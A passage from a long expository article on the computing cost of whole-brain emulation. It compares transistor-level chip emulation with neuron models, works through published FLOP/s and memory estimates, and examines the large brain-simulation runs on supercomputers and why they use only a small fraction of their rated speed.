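The last row of the table comes from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of simple logic circuits that its user can connect in any pattern. In December 2010 Peter Monta began converting the 6502's circuit into a form that an FPGA could run. He turned most of the transistors into logic gates and storage elements, and modelled the rest with coarse numerical values for voltage and current. The FPGA ran at about 50 MHz and imitated the 6502 at its full speed of 1 MHz, an overhead of about 50 FPGA cycles per 6502 cycle. Monta plugged the FPGA into an original Atari console in place of the processor, and the console ran *Space Invaders*.

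NESdev Wiki reports that the same design reached about 4,000 guest cycles a second when software simulated it on an ordinary computer. If that computer ran at 3 GHz, the overhead was 750,000 host cycles per guest cycle. The guest and the level of detail were the same, so the 15,000-fold difference came from the host. An FPGA gives each part of the guest its own circuit, and all these circuits can work at once.

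But parallel hardware doesn't always make a simulation faster. A hobby project by erspicu simulates the transistors in the main chips of the Nintendo Entertainment System and runs about 473 times slower than the real console, by the developer's measurements. A version for a graphics processor, which can do thousands of calculations at a time, was about 11 times slower than the version for a single processor core. Dividing the simulated chips among several cores made the simulation about 15 times slower.

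Graphics processors are efficient when they apply the same operation to a large block of data. In the simulated console, each event affects a group of 1.4 wires on average, and the groups are scattered over the chips. The processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, a limit known as the von Neumann bottleneck. Spikes in a brain are also small, scattered events, so a brain model may face the same delays.

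### The pocket calculator

Byrnes argues that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to reproduce what a brain can do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, and get the same answer after vastly more work. Byrnes thinks simulating neurons is like the second method. If programmers understood the brain's learning algorithms and wrote them directly, he would divide his estimate of the computing AGI needs by perhaps 100, though he acknowledges that he doesn't justify that number.

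The 6502 figures suggest how large the factor is for an actual chip. The 6502 has no multiplication instruction, so its programs multiply two small numbers by repeated shifting and adding, which takes on the order of 100 clock cycles. To reproduce that multiplication, *perfect6502* would need about 100 × 120,000, or 12 million, host cycles. An instruction-level emulator with an overhead of 8 would need about 800 host cycles. A modern processor's own multiplication instruction takes about 3 cycles.

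The direct method thus takes about 4 million times fewer cycles than simulating the transistors, but this saving depends on two kinds of knowledge. A programmer needs the 6502's instruction set, which is in the manual, to get from 12 million cycles to 800. Getting from 800 to 3 also requires working out that this particular routine multiplies. Neuroscientists have no manual for the brain, and they have worked out the computations of only some of its circuits.

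Multiplication is also an unusually favourable example, because laptops have a circuit made for it. A host may have no such circuit for the operations a brain relies on. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, made this objection in reply to Byrnes. Graphics processors reach their advertised speeds only on tables of numbers with few zeros. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a brain model in that form would consist mostly of zeros. Cannell thought it would need about a thousand times more computation than Byrnes had allowed. Byrnes had himself written that the same algorithm might suit one kind of hardware far better than another.

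Emulator programmers already save computation as in the calculator example, by replacing a whole component of a console, such as a sound chip, with ordinary code that has the same observable effects. The mGBA project describes this as practically a requirement for emulating modern consoles. Writing the replacement takes a lot of research into the component and the code that runs on it, and early versions often have many bugs that a step-by-step imitation would have avoided.

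### Whether brains have layers that can be dropped

The calculator comparison assumes that an imitator can ignore everything below a certain level, and chip designers work to make that true. The voltage on a wire can take any value, but the circuits treat everything above one threshold as a 1 and everything below another as a 0, and they wait for the clock before using the result. Small variations in voltage therefore don't affect the program. The instruction set is another such layer. A manufacturer can redesign every transistor, and old programs will still run if the new chip executes the same instructions.

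Natural selection preserves whatever works, even if these layers are not cleanly separated and the chemistry inside a cell affects the behaviour of a whole network. Brains may still have usable layers. Scale separation can arise without design, as it does in lasers, and a brain that works despite constant molecular noise cannot depend on the exact position of each molecule. Spikes are also nearly all-or-nothing, like the 1s and 0s in a chip. But their timing can vary continuously, and slow chemical changes alter how readily neurons fire, so it is still uncertain what modellers can leave out.

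Even on a computer designed in layers, a program's behaviour can depend on details below the layer being imitated. The FPGA version of the 6502 passed a test of all the official instructions but failed on 16 unofficial ones, whose results depend on analogue effects inside the chip. Programmers of the 1980s and 1990s sometimes relied on such quirks, deliberately or by accident, and emulators that left them out broke the games. *Why Accuracy Matters* (byuu, 2011) lists many examples. In *Air Strike Patrol*, the shadow that shows where the player's bombs will land disappears. In *Sink or Swim*, a room that should fill slowly with water may flood at once. *Der Langrisser* freezes, often after hours of play, and users had reported this fault in the most popular emulator 13 years earlier.

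The last level of *Speedy Gonzales* has a switch that the player must hit to finish the game. Hitting it froze the game in every emulator except bsnes. SNESdev Wiki's *Tricky to emulate games* attributes the freeze to a quirk called open bus. A program that reads from an address with nothing connected to it gets whatever value was last on the wires. On a real Super Nintendo, a background data transfer changes that value, and the game continues only after the change. In an emulator that doesn't reproduce the quirk, the game hangs because the value never changes. Someone could play for two hours without noticing anything wrong, and most other games don't depend on the effect.

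A brain model with a wrong simplification might fail in the same way, passing every short test of ordinary behaviour and breaking down only in rare conditions or after a long run. Wrong simplifications can also mislead people who build on them. Hobbyists who made new levels for *Super Mario World* used a music tool that its author had tested only on an inaccurate emulator, and about half of the modified games in one large collection would not run on a real console.

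An emulator is hard to fix when its programmers can't see inside the original machine. In near.sh's *Edge of Emulation* (2020), byuu explains that the Super Nintendo's video chips store data that no program can read, so emulator programmers had to guess from the picture when the chips updated it. byuu compares the task to solving 2x + y = 120, which has several solutions, including x = 30, y = 60 and x = 10, y = 100. The real problem has hundreds of unknowns. A guess that fixes one game can break another, and checking each guess properly would mean retesting more than 3,500 games.

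byuu thought the surest remedy was to photograph the video chips at high magnification and trace their circuits, as the Visual6502 project had done with the 6502. That works for a chip because engineers can tell how a transistor behaves from its connections. Brain mappers cannot yet do the same, because their images do not show most of a neuron's parameters. If they infer the missing values from recordings of brain activity, many different sets of values could fit the same data, as with the video chips.

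## Counting the operations a brain simulation needs

Researchers estimate the cost of a brain emulation from a list of the brain's parts. They choose a level of detail, count the parts that a model at that level must keep track of, and multiply:

FLOP/s = parts × updates per second × operations per update.

A model that updates 1,000 neurons 1,000 times a second, at 10 operations per update, needs 10 million FLOP/s to run at natural speed. For a human brain, published estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations a second, mostly because people disagree about which parts to count and how often to update them.

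### Atoms and molecules

The most literal approach follows every molecule as it moves and collides. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of molecules in a human brain at about 10^25. Molecules vibrate so fast that the simulation has to advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per molecule per step:

10^25 × 10^15 × 10^3 = 10^43 FLOP/s.

Counting atoms also gives 10^43 operations per second, assuming 10^26 atoms and 100 operations per atom at each time step. This estimate leaves out quantum effects, for which Sandberg and Bostrom give no total.

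El Capitan, an American supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, would need about 180 million billion years to simulate one second of brain activity this way. It would also need about 60 billion times its memory to store the type, position, velocity and state of every molecule in the brain, at 31 bytes per molecule.

Researchers simulate atoms, but only in very small systems. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, typically cover a few nanoseconds or less. The best hardware extends this to a few microseconds, but many important channel processes take milliseconds or longer. They consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron atom by atom, but expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by showing how a channel behaves so that modellers can represent it with a formula.

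### Stretches of membrane

The formulas that modellers use most for this purpose come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked them out in 1952 from experiments on a giant nerve fibre in the squid. They treated the membrane as an electrical circuit. It stores charge as a capacitor does, and its channels act as resistors whose resistance changes with the voltage. For a stretch of membrane at voltage V,

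C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current flowing in from outside. The other three terms are the currents that pass through sodium channels, potassium channels and a steady leak. Each g is the conductance when all channels of that kind are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops.

The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and give the fraction of each kind of gate that is open. A sodium channel in the model has three m gates and one h gate, and conducts only when all four are open. If half the m gates and 60 per cent of the h gates are open, then 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5 per cent, of the sodium channels conduct. The gates follow equations of the form

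dm/dt = α(V) (1 − m) − β(V) m,

where α is the rate at which closed gates open, β is the rate at which open gates close, and both depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises, the m gates open quickly, sodium flows in and the voltage rises further. The h gates then close and the n gates open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls again. This rise and fall is the spike.

A computer solves the equations in small time steps. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Eugene Izhikevich estimated that simulating one stretch of membrane takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s.

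The voltage differs from one part of a neuron to another, so a compartment model has a copy of the equations for each piece of the cell and adds the currents that flow between neighbouring pieces. The number of pieces depends on how fast a voltage fades along a fibre. At distance x from its source, it falls to

V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ),

where λ, the length constant, is a few millimetres. Over a twentieth of that distance the voltage drops by about 5 per cent, and modellers commonly accept a single value for a piece of that size. But dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its synapses, fork so often that many pieces must be 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom end up with roughly one compartment per synapse, which means 10^4 per neuron and 10^15 for the brain.

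Using Izhikevich's operation count, simulating these compartments takes about 10^21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom give a total of 10^22 FLOP/s, apparently because they count 1,000 operations for every tenth of a millisecond, although they describe that as the number needed for a full millisecond.

The total depends heavily on the number of compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five per neuron are thought to be enough in many situations to capture how the dendrites and the cell body influence each other. Simulating five compartments in each of 86 billion neurons with the same equations takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 2,000 times less than simulating one compartment per synapse.

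### Whole neurons

A point neuron has only one compartment, and modellers usually simplify its equations too. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I.

The incoming current I, multiplied by the membrane's resistance R, raises the voltage V, which leaks back toward its resting value over a time τ. When V crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The model has no ion channels and does not calculate the shape of the spike.

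Izhikevich had published a slightly richer model in 2003. It adds a second variable, u, which makes the cell recover after firing:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bv − u).

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets v to a value c and adds d to u. A modeller can choose a, b, c and d to make the neuron fire regularly, in bursts or in several other patterns seen in real cells. The table gives Izhikevich's counts and, in the last column, those counts multiplied by 86 billion neurons.

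| Model | Operations per millisecond | Biological features it can reproduce | FLOP/s for a human brain, without synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 3 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Integrate-and-fire, with firing that slows under steady input | 10 | 5 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 21 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 19 | 10^17 |

On these figures, Izhikevich's model does as much as Hodgkin and Huxley's with about a ninetieth of the operations. Sandberg and Bostrom took this as a sign that modellers might cut the computation needed for emulation a hundredfold without losing much.

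Later work by Skocik and Long (2014) makes the saving look less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues, who draw on it, put Izhikevich's model at 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse time steps, but at hundreds or even thousands for an accurate solution. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations take from a few hundred to well over a thousand, so most of the ninetyfold advantage could disappear at high accuracy. The behaviour of Izhikevich's model can also change with the size of the time step, so a firing pattern that appears at a coarse step may not be a property of the equations. Zanichelli and colleagues add that studies still disagree about which model is the most efficient, because they use different tests and code.

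### Synapses

Izhikevich's counts leave out synapses, which outnumber the brain's neurons by at least a thousand to one. The number of operations synapses add depends on how often the program updates them. Many simulators update every synapse at every time step, whether or not anything has happened there. With 10^15 synapses, 1,000 steps a second and 10 operations per update, this requires 10^19 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom use these factors for a spiking network, although they print the total as 10^18.

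The alternative is to do a calculation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counted this way. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. His estimate for synapses is

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes a second) = 10^13 to 10^15 events a second,

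and at 1 to 100 operations per event, this comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The firing rate Carlsmith uses is lower than most recordings suggest, and he justifies it mainly by the brain's energy supply. Each spike uses energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough for an average of only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire too rarely to be noticed. If the true average were nearer 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

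Carlsmith's minimum of one operation per event assumes that a spike just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. His maximum of 100 operations allows for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, which another researcher had estimated at 40 operations, and for anything Carlsmith might have missed.

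Once the program skips idle synapses, updating the neurons makes up a significant share of the operations. At Carlsmith's rates, a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives 1,000 to 10,000 spikes a second, which takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations at one per spike. If the program also updates the neuron's voltage every millisecond, at 5 to 13 operations per update, that takes about as many, 5,000 to 13,000 a second.

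Zanichelli and colleagues think this event-driven method could reduce the computation needed for a whole-brain simulation by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when neurons fire often, because the program must track a huge number of spikes in transit. Gap junctions also greatly increase the computation, since current can flow through them continuously. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe continuous changes, so a program using them cannot easily wait until the next spike to update a cell.

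### Totals for a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for running a human brain at natural speed cover eight of their eleven levels of detail, leaving out the two coarsest levels and the quantum level.

| Level | Parts to track | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population model | 10^13 connections between groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
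| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, 100 substances in each | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 substances in each | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | As level 7, with 10 states for each protein | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | As level 7, with 100 states or locations for each | 10^30 | 10^9 |
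| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

A level 5 simulation needs ten thousand times as much arithmetic as a level 4 simulation, but almost the same amount of memory. A synapse at level 4 takes 8 bytes and a compartment at level 5 takes 10, but updating the compartment takes far more calculation.

Existing computers are fast enough for the arithmetic at level 4. El Capitan exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s, and the AI company xAI has built a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors that could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at lower precision. Level 5 would take about a hundred such clusters, and level 6 about 100,000.

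In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of model: a simpler one with integrate-and-fire neurons, and a more complex one with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. For a mouse brain, they estimated 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or roughly 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes in total.

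For other animals, Schons offers a broader rule of thumb that each fairly simple neuron needs 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the fly and human rows below.

| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory | Hardware, according to Zanichelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 0.1 to 14 gigabytes | One modern graphics processor |
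| Mouse | 70 million | About 10^14 | 1 to 2 terabytes | A small cluster |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^17 to 10^18 | 90 to 9,000 terabytes | A very large cluster |

These figures are crude, in part because a fly's neurons have fewer synapses than a human's, but they are good enough to show that computing power is not what prevents a fly emulation. Schons says in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a modern laptop can comfortably run a brain the size of an insect's.

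The human estimate roughly agrees with Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, but both simplify the brain in similar ways. Neither of the 2025 models includes glia or neuromodulation. Both also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so a person emulated this way could not remember anything new for long.

For larger brains, memory may be harder to provide than processing power. A single advanced graphics processor is fast enough to run the mouse model, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, and storing the model's neurons and synapses would take four to seven such processors. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. In 2004, the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory.

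The von Neumann bottleneck, the limit on how fast data can move between memory and processor, is a further problem. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20 graphics processors and a human brain 20,000, and that the 20,000 would spend most of their time moving data.

### Carlsmith's estimate for human abilities

Carlsmith set out to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do any intellectual task that a human brain can do, not how much an emulation would need. One such task is reading a description of a difficult software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He trusted the "mechanistic method" most, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform such tasks.

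The method relies on the argument that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives and sends the right signals can therefore ignore everything else in the cell. Carlsmith divides what must be modelled into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and other mechanisms, such as those involving glia and neuromodulators. He finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover ordinary signalling and learning, and that the other mechanisms would add comparatively little.

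Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match human performance, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He gave less weight to estimates that scale up from artificial systems that can already do the job of part of the brain. He also warned that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and probably leaned toward low numbers.

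Carlsmith's central figure is a thousand times lower than the roadmap's for a spiking network, partly because the two estimates have different aims. He compares his problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. The builder might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer, and the finished bridge would not be a copy of the steel one. Similarly, a program could match human abilities at 10^15 FLOP/s without emulating any brain.

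The estimates also make different assumptions about the computer running the simulation. Carlsmith assumes it has enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy, with no significant overhead. That was a reasonable way to isolate the number of operations, but the 6502 simulations show that a real computer can fall far short of this ideal, so the price of an actual machine can't be worked out from his figure alone.

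Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out the computation needed to find the right program. In 2020, ten graphics processors at about $10,000 each supplied 10^15 FLOP/s, so $100,000 would have bought enough hardware if someone had known what to run on it. Finding a program by training can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. Brain modellers likewise need extra computation to adjust a model's parameters to fit recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues left this computation out of their totals because they found no reliable way to estimate it.

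### An upper bound from energy

Carlsmith also looked for a ceiling, using a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

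20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Sandberg made a similar calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10^22, because he used a smaller energy per bit.

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer never needs more than one operation to reproduce each bit erasure in the brain. This seems generous, since a single floating-point operation handles many bits. Carlsmith also cites a 1998 estimate that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves about 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. This is close to the mechanistic range, although bits and floating-point operations are different units.

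But the assumption can fail, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. A physical process that erases nothing can in principle use less, however hard it is to calculate. For example, the chemicals a synapse releases spread across the gap by themselves, but a computer has to calculate their movement step by step. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to every kind of brain simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 6 is more than a thousand times higher than the ceiling, because a simulation at that level must calculate a lot of chemistry whether or not the brain uses it to think.

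Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive either. He still thought it unlikely that matching human abilities would take more computation than the ceiling, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it would not, and partly because his other methods gave much lower estimates.

### Reasons the count could be higher

Dendrites may do much more than add up their inputs. When several neighbouring synapses receive spikes at nearly the same time, a dendrite can produce a local spike, so the effect of a synapse depends on activity at the synapses near it. In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event for such interactions and arrived at 10^19 calculations a second for the brain.

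In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the spikes of a detailed compartment model of one large cortical neuron, given random input at its synapses. A network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide, predicted the spikes very accurately at a resolution of one millisecond. Carlsmith estimates that this network and some similar ones need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

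However, a network that succeeds shows only that its size is sufficient, and a smaller one might also work. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage in a detailed model of a different cortical neuron with over 90 per cent accuracy by adding up all its inputs and passing the sum through one nonlinear function, which takes very little computation. They used input patterns like those in a living brain, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues used random ones, so the extra complexity may matter mainly for inputs that a neuron seldom receives. The two neurons also differ in type, so the comparison is inconclusive.

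The computation needed to simulate learning depends on how much synaptic chemistry the model includes. Many models change a synapse according to whether a spike arrives just before or just after the receiving neuron fires, which takes a few operations per event. The most detailed models of synaptic chemistry include more than 30 substances. If a program updated 30 substances in each of 10^15 synapses every millisecond, at 10 operations per update, it would need 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s for learning alone. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a handful of variables per synapse to cover most of what experimenters have observed, but they say it is unclear whether the full chemistry is needed.

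Slow processes add relatively few operations per second, even when they are complex. Long-term memory requires neurons to switch genes on and off over minutes to hours. Suppose a program tracked 10,000 genes in each of 10^11 neurons and used 1,000 operations to update each gene once a minute. It would need about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a small fraction of the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. The same chemistry would require far more computation if a model had to follow it separately in every compartment, thousands of times a second, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume from level 6 upward.

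Glia are about as numerous as neurons. If a glial cell took as much computation as a neuron and its synapses, including glia would only double the total. Proteins could add far more, because a single protein can exist in many chemically altered states. If these states matter in combination, a model might have to store data for individual molecules. Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate rodent cortex in detail, has estimated 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecular simulation of the human brain.

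Carlsmith's argument about signals is the main reply to the claim that a simulation must model a cell's proteins. However complicated a cell's chemistry is, the cell sends out only a few spikes a second and some slower chemical messages, so a simple rule might predict them. But a short output can depend on a long calculation, as when a chess program does a lot of computation to choose a move that takes only a few bytes to write down. Experimenters have to find out whether a simple rule exists for neurons.

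### Choosing a level

The 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, whose estimates run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. More careful counting cannot narrow this ten-million-fold range, because each estimate depends on the assumption that its level is detailed enough.

Agreement between estimates doesn't help much either. Carlsmith lists at least nine estimates published between 1989 and 2017 that fall between about 10^12 and 10^17 operations a second. All of them multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so if brains depend on something this method omits, they are all too low.

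Carlsmith noticed that some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before they add anything, while others start with the full biology and want evidence before they leave anything out. There is so little evidence either way that an expert's estimate depends largely on where they start.

Tests on single neurons provide some evidence. Gerstner and Naud reported in 2009 that an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of one kind of cortical neuron and 82 per cent of another's. The experimenters had injected current into the cells, and Carlsmith points out that injecting it into the cell body bypasses whatever the dendrites do. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions need to be. Carlsmith compares a partly successful model to someone who can predict the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation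 but cannot say anything meaningful.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a more direct test. Researchers would build a "gold standard" model of a small system at the highest possible resolution, then remove detail and see when its behaviour changes. The test's reliability depends on how accurate the gold standard is. Beniaguev and Ujfalussy both used detailed compartment models in place of real neurons, and the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that it isn't obvious such models capture what a neuron does.

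## Large brain simulations on conventional supercomputers

The supercomputer El Capitan can already do the arithmetic that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated a spiking network the size of a human brain would need. Two teams have now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and others have run smaller ones, which lets researchers check the estimates against real machines. The largest run so far used about 1 per cent of its machine's rated speed.

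### The main runs

The K computer in Kobe, Japan, ran the best known of the early simulated networks. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from RIKEN, the institute that housed the machine, reports a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses running on 82,944 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. RIKEN described the network as 1 per cent of the brain's. It had 2 per cent of the brain's neurons and between 1 and 10 per cent of its synapses, depending on the estimate used for the brain's total.

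The table compares the run on K with four later runs. The macaque figures come from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The figures for the other three come from *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), except Fudan's slowdown, which Schons reports. For Fugaku and LineShine, the speed column gives the arithmetic rate the program sustained.

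| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Speed | Wiring from a real brain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | K, 82,944 processors | 2,400 times slower than life | No, random |
| Human scale, Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics processors | 120 times slower | Not synapse by synapse |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s (estimated) | Not synapse by synapse |
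| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 graphics processors | 15 times slower | In outline, from traced nerve fibres |
| Human scale, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s | In outline, from brain scans |

No entry in the last column is a plain yes, because nobody has mapped all the synapses of a mammal's brain. Fudan's network also has only about 560 synapses per neuron, and its total synapse count is less than half the lowest estimate for a human brain.

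The mouse simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, had about 60 neurons per node, while each of Fudan's graphics processors had about six million. The gap is partly a matter of choice, because dividing a small network among many processors makes it run faster. But the Fugaku neurons were also biophysical models, which take much more arithmetic than point neurons. Detailed models run slowly on smaller machines too. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a detailed model of one area of rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes, which is about 860 times slower than real time.

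In 2020 Tadashi Yamazaki and his collaborators reported running a human-scale model of the cerebellum on the K computer. The cerebellum has at least half of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses, so a human-scale neuron count is easier to reach there than in the cortex.

The largest random network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To measure the memory and construction time for larger networks, they had four processors each build a share of one as if the rest existed, but no spikes passed between neurons. They projected a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. That run has not taken place, although it was widely reported, and Futurism wrote in January 2026 that a team had demonstrated a network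 matching the human cortex. Golosio and colleagues count 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex, so 100 trillion would be less than a third of them. Other brain research on JUPITER in 2026 analysed images of brain tissue and did not simulate neurons, as NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes.

### Why the machines run below their rated speed

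K's rated speed was 10.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to Dice's *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013). It could have done 2.5 × 10^19 operations in the 40 minutes it took to simulate one second. If the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, which is typical of such test networks, about 7 × 10^13 spikes arrived at synapses in that simulated second. K had time for about 350,000 operations per arriving spike, while Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100.

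That rated speed comes from a test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a huge set of equations. The numbers are stored in orderly tables, and the processors can use each one many times after fetching it. A spiking network is nearly the opposite, as the LineShine run shows.

Each neuron in that run has about 1,200 synapses. The program divides the neurons among 294,912 processes, 16 to a node. When a neuron fires, its process must notify every other process that has one of the target neurons. Feng and colleagues found that a process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and that the average message is 357 bytes long. The network links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages of this size would use about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. A LineShine network connection can transmit 357 bytes in about 14 billionths of a second, but a message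 takes about 75 times as long to cross a single hop between nodes.

The processes also have to wait for one another. Before a process can calculate the next time step, it must have every spike due to arrive in that step, so the slowest process sets the pace for all of them. Some brain regions fire more often and have denser connections than others, so the processes that simulate them have more work to do. The time a spike takes to travel along a nerve fibre helps a little. In the LineShine model this delay averages 76 time steps, which leaves the program plenty of time to deliver most spikes. But the shortest delay is a single step, so the processes must still exchange messages often.

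Once a spike reaches the right process, the program has to find the target neurons in memory and change their state. Their data is scattered, so the processor keeps fetching small pieces from unrelated addresses. The von Neumann bottleneck slows the simulation most at this step. A LineShine node can do 120.6 trillion operations a second, but its fast memory delivers only about 8 trillion bytes a second. If each arriving spike requires 8 bytes from memory and one or two operations, the memory can supply data for a trillion such events a second. The processors then do one or two trillion operations a second, or 1 to 2 per cent of what they could do.

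The 18,432 nodes sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1 per cent of their combined rating of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This measured figure is close to the one from my 8-byte example, but partly by luck, because the example leaves out neuron updates and communication.

Several processor cores may also try to change the same neuron at once. Suppose two cores are each processing a spike that should add 1 to a voltage of 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its answer, both write 6, and the effect of one spike is lost. Most programs prevent this by making one core wait for the other. Feng and colleagues instead divide the work in advance so that no two cores can write to the same memory address at once. They also bundle small messages bound for the same part of the machine, and send spikes early when the delays allow it.

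These measures let the program grow without slowing down much. Feng and colleagues report a "weak-scaling efficiency" of 91 per cent, which means that when the network and the machine grow together, each step takes about 10 per cent longer. The program can scale this well while using 1 per cent of the rated speed, because a small part of the machine wastes nearly as large a share of its capacity as the whole. Other programs scale worse. In *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture for Heterogeneous and Distributed Neural Simulation* (2026), a network on 30 computers took 2.8 times as long to simulate as a network a tenth of its size on three computers. The larger network had 860 million neurons and needed up to 667 seconds to simulate a tenth of a second.

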